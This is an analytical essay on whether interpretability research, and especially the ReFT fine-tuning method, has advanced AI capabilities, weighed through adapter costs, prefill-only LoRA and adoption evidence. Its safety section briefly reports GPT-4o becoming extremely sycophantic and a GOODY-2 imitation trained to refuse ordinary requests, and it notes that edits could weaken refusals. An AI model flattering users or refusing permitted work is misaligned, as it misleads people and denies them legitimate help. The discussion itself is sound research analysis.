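*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways that interpretability could advance capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it perform better. A finding might give someone else the idea for a better design. Interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development, for example by showing quickly whether fine-tuning has taught a model a particular concept.

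At the time, they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that research on induction heads had been a core motivation. (An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next.) Apart from these, they thought work on interpreting particular networks had been "counterfactually responsible for very few capability gains". Most progress had come from broad insights and trial and error.

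Hobbhahn and Chan don't find this history very reassuring. They expect better interpretability tools to help safety and capabilities in proportion, so the lack of gains may only mean that the tools were not yet good enough to help with either. They recommend showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

The researchers consulted disagreed with one another. Stephen Casper pointed out that techniques for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse. Neel Nanda thought interpretability had so far done little for either capabilities or alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended), and he opposed secrecy because he wanted the field to grow. A contributor named Lucius thought alignment would require enough understanding to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and expected that understanding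 to carry a high risk of massive capability gains.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a co-author of *ReFT* and *PreFT*, responds to the opposite complaint, that interpretability does too little to improve models. He gives several counterexamples. In 2013, two researchers used a new method for inspecting image networks to find a record-setting classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which need less compute than attention to process long texts. Potts also credits causal abstraction with improving the steering of language models. He wants the field to "book some more concrete wins" of this kind.

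Potts's examples are compatible with Hobbhahn and Chan's doubts, because analysis can lead to a better model and still add little to capabilities if someone would soon have found the same improvement by trial and error.

### Gains over what people would otherwise have used

Realized spillover is the gain over what people would otherwise have used. For a method such as ReFT, a rough formula is:

realized spillover = number of uses × (average result with ReFT − average result with the alternative)

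The result can be accuracy, cost or anything else that matters to the user. If someone would have had the same idea two years later, the spillover is only two years of benefit. The spillover can also be negative, for example if someone chooses ReFT for a task that LoRA does better.

Orgad and colleagues use a similar standard to judge whether interpretability is useful. They count only decisions that people would not have made without the insight, and they measure a method by its advantage over simpler ones such as prompting or fine-tuning. They complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve".

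The sizes of adapters for LLaMA-7B show why the alternative matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, each with an adapter, and keeps 32 adapters on the GPU at a time. Suppose also that LoRA and LoReFT give equally good answers. The adapter sizes below follow from parameter counts at two bytes each, but the company and its needs are illustrative:

| Adapter | Size of one | 1,000 in storage | 32 on the GPU |
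|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 112 MB | 112 GB | 3.6 GB |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 5 MB | 5 GB | 0.16 GB |
| LoReFT, rank 8 | 4 MB | 4 GB | 0.13 GB |

Replacing the 112 MB adapters with 4 MB ones saves 108 GB of storage, which would fit on a cheap memory card. The 3.5 GB saved on the GPU is more valuable because the engine can use it for the KV cache. LLaMA-7B uses about half a megabyte of cache per token, so the cache could hold about 6,600 more tokens, an increase of 5 or 6% on an 80 GB GPU.

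This saving is real but small, and the model gains no new abilities. If the company would otherwise have used rank-1 LoRA, the saving almost disappears. The 28-fold reduction in adapter size is therefore a poor measure of spillover. The result would be different if LoRA failed at the task, or if the adapters had to fit on a device with hardly any free memory.

It is also unclear how much of ReFT's performance comes from interpretability. RED had already trained edits to hidden states, and the 2021 LoRA paper included a baseline that tuned hidden-layer activations. ReFT works about as well without the subtraction it inherited from interchange interventions. Wu, Arora and colleagues came to the method through interpretability, but other researchers could probably have arrived at something like DiReFT from LoRA.

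### Direct use of ReFT

Direct use of ReFT would cause much capability spillover only if many people used it or a few gained a lot from it. There is little public evidence that people use it, and the gain per use looks small because LoRA adapters of similar size did about as well in the 2026 comparisons.

The two possible exceptions are LoReFT's 2024 lead on commonsense questions, if it holds against a better-tuned LoRA, and training with very little data, which could help people who want a personal model. But in the instruction test, Wu, Arora and colleagues trained LoReFT on 1,000 examples and gave no score for LoRA trained on the same examples, so the result doesn't show how much ReFT added.

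### Prefill-only LoRA and other derived methods

A method can also matter through later methods that draw on it. For ReFT, the strongest candidate is prefill-only LoRA, which Lanpouthakoun and colleagues introduced along with prefill-only ReFT. It nearly doubled throughput on a 70-billion-parameter model, and it uses the ordinary LoRA format, so it could spread without anyone adopting ReFT.

The connection to ReFT is plausible. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues say they chose ReFT because its inventors designed it for edits at particular tokens. Four of those inventors were on the team, so limiting a LoRA adapter to certain tokens was probably a natural step.

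However, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues stop applying the adapter at the end of the prompt because of the economics of serving. Engineers already treat prefill and decode as different kinds of work and increasingly run them on separate machines. The paper also cites two earlier methods that apply LoRA only at chosen positions, one of which is Activated LoRA. Neither limits the adapter to the prompt, but that would have been a small change, and someone working on serving might well have made it within a few years without ReFT.

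The potential gain depends on how much of a provider's work involves many different adapters. Suppose, again for illustration, that such requests take up 5% of its GPU time. At 1.87 times the throughput, they would need only 2.7%, saving 2.3% of the provider's total GPU time. That could be a lot of money for a large company, though answers on some tasks would be slightly worse. A business built entirely on personalized models could save almost half of its GPU time.

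So far this spillover is only potential. The method is in a research fork from May 2026, and none of the sources considered here reports a company using it. If prefill-only LoRA becomes common, it will also reduce the gain from using ReFT directly.

### Ideas in mainstream training

Research can change how people build models even if nobody runs its code. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) looked for such influence in natural language processing. They built a citation graph from more than 185,000 papers, surveyed 138 researchers and annotated 556 papers by hand. Other researchers often cited work on interpretability and analysis, considered it important for progress, and relied on its findings and terminology.

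Mosbach and colleagues found that ideas from interpretability have had real influence, but citations and opinions don't show that models improved as a result. Orgad and colleagues describe this influence as mostly conceptual, because in most citations, researchers don't credit interpretability with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

Induction heads are a clearer case. According to Orgad and colleagues, their discovery revealed a mechanism for learning from examples in the prompt that older state space models lacked. This finding directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer state space model that can select which information to keep as it reads.

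The sources considered here show no comparable path from ReFT to mainstream training, such as a developer reporting that it changed its training because of a ReFT result. The closest candidate is the general idea that a very small change can adapt a large model, but LoRA's inventors had already proposed a version of it in 2021. The later finding that rank-1 LoRA is enough for some reinforcement learning came from experiments on LoRA. At least one idea appeared in LoRA research before it reached ReFT, whose 2026 repair uses a scaling factor much like the one a LoRA researcher proposed in 2023.

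### Steering, guardrails and other safety uses

Capability spillover has to be weighed against safety benefits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys interpretability for AI safety and includes steering and monitoring among its uses. Monitoring means checking a model's hidden states for signs of trouble. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the dangerous failures that behavioral tests miss.

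ReFT could in principle provide a guardrail, such as a small edit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In the imitation of GOODY-2, five examples were enough to make a model refuse ordinary requests, but a useful guardrail must also allow harmless requests and still work when people try to get around it. None of the ReFT experiments described here tested this. The same training could presumably also weaken a model's refusals, so making behavior easier to edit doesn't necessarily improve safety.

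Orgad and colleagues suggest asking whether steering improves refusals more than a well-chosen prompt or a small LoRA adapter does. They cite the AxBench benchmark as evidence that prompting and fine-tuning often steer language models better than interpretability methods do. ReFT is both a fine-tuning method and an interpretability method, so this general result doesn't show how well it would work as a guardrail.

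Potts is also skeptical about interpretability's safety record so far. He discusses an episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. But Orgad and colleagues mention that Anthropic analyzed a Claude model's internal activations during a safety audit.

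ReFT may have helped safety more through what it suggests about neural networks than through its use. Wu, Arora and colleagues found that edits in a small subspace, spread over many neurons, could make a base model follow instructions. They call this a serious challenge to research that interprets neurons one at a time. If they are right, safety researchers could avoid some mistakes without deploying a ReFT adapter. But the lesson is tentative, because Wu, Arora and colleagues don't know whether the edits create new causal pathways or strengthen existing ones.

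### From low use to low spillover

It is tempting to conclude from the usage figures that ReFT has caused little capability spillover. The argument needs several steps:

1. Few people use ReFT in public.
2. Private use is also rare.
3. Use will stay low.
4. Each use adds little compared with LoRA.
5. ReFT has little influence except through use.

The evidence for low public use is good despite the gaps in the counts, but private use is much harder to judge. AI laboratories write much of their own software, and the ReFT formula takes only a few lines of code, so a laboratory could use it without downloading *pyreft*. Methods like ReFT also need access to a model's hidden states, and for most of the strongest models only the companies that own them have that access. Public counts therefore mainly cover open models, while a large effect on the most advanced systems would probably start in private.

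The lack of reports from laboratories is only weak evidence against private use. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that someone starts with a 10% estimate that a major laboratory uses ReFT heavily, and thinks there is a 70% chance that such a laboratory wouldn't report it. The lack of reports should then lower the estimate only to about 7%. The starting estimate is low because a laboratory can train all the weights of its own models, and the published comparisons give it little reason to prefer ReFT when it wants a small adapter.

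Use could also grow later. The repaired version of ReFT has been available only since May 2026. Potts points out that neural networks and reinforcement learning were unfashionable before they became central to AI, though many more methods have stayed unfashionable.

There is fairly good evidence that each use of representation fine-tuning adds little accuracy, at least on the models and tasks that researchers have tested. The evidence that it adds little to serving speed is weaker, because small models ran noticeably faster with DiReFT than with prefill-only LoRA. But few people have benefited from that speed so far, because few use the method.

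The last step is the weakest in principle, because a paper can influence model design through an idea, as the work on induction heads did. A researcher could have read *ReFT*, learned something about where models store information, and used it in a project that never mentions the paper. But this is true of almost any paper, so the possibility alone is not evidence of influence. Evidence would be a technical report that credits ReFT, an account from someone who worked on the model, or a design that closely follows the method. Without any of these, the possibility of hidden influence makes the estimate less certain but not much higher.

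ReFT has therefore probably produced little spillover through public use so far. The argument supports weaker conclusions about private use and very few about what will happen later.

### What one method can show about a whole field

Even if we knew that ReFT had produced no spillover, we could infer little from that about interpretability in general. Hobbhahn and Chan expect impact to be heavy-tailed, with most findings leading to no major advance and a few having very large effects. They warn researchers not to conclude from five harmless minor publications that a major one will be harmless too.

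Suppose one interpretability finding in 50 leads to a large capability gain. A finding chosen at random would then lead to no such gain 98% of the time, and a random sample of 20 would include none that did about two times in three. The field could still have a large total effect through a finding the sample missed.

ReFT is a somewhat more informative case than a randomly chosen method would be, because its inventors set out to turn interpretability into better fine-tuning and released software to help people use it. If such attempts usually succeeded, we would expect ReFT to be used more. Its low adoption is therefore weak evidence against the idea that interpretability readily produces better training methods. It is almost no evidence about discoveries that inspire new architectures, or about tools that help developers find faults in their models.

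Casper questions whether mechanistic interpretability is the right category to ask about, since different kinds of research have different implications for safety and capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise consider foundational insights riskier than techniques for detecting what a model represents. Induction heads and ReFT both came from studying the inside of transformers, but induction heads changed how researchers thought about architecture, while ReFT offered an alternative to LoRA, which already worked well. The average effect of such different work on capabilities would be a poor guide to the effect of the next discovery.

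The field is also changing. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that early interpretability was too weak to help much with either safety or capabilities, the adoption record from 2024 to 2026 could look reassuring shortly before the tools become strong enough to help with either.

### Missing tools or a missing advantage

How long any reassurance will last depends on why ReFT is little used. Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability methods often require users to understand a model's internals and learn specialized libraries. People outside the field rarely do so when a simpler method exists. This description fits the original *pyreft* fairly well.

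Such barriers can disappear quickly. ReFT's research group removed several in 2026. If the maintainers of vLLM adopted the group's fork, a company could try ReFT without building its own engine. Anyone relying on poor software to limit spillover would then have little protection against it.

A lack of advantage is a more lasting barrier to adoption. If a well-tuned LoRA adapter gives the same answers using the same resources, better software for ReFT would make switching easier but wouldn't give people a reason to switch. Even if many people did, the capability spillover would be small because they would gain so little over LoRA. New models or tasks could change this, but someone would have to find a benefit first.

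The evidence suggests that ReFT has seen little use mainly because it offers no clear accuracy advantage, since it did not consistently beat LoRA even after the 2026 repair. The adoption record is less reassuring about capability spillover from prefill-only LoRA, which has a large measured speed advantage and mainly lacks support in the standard engines.
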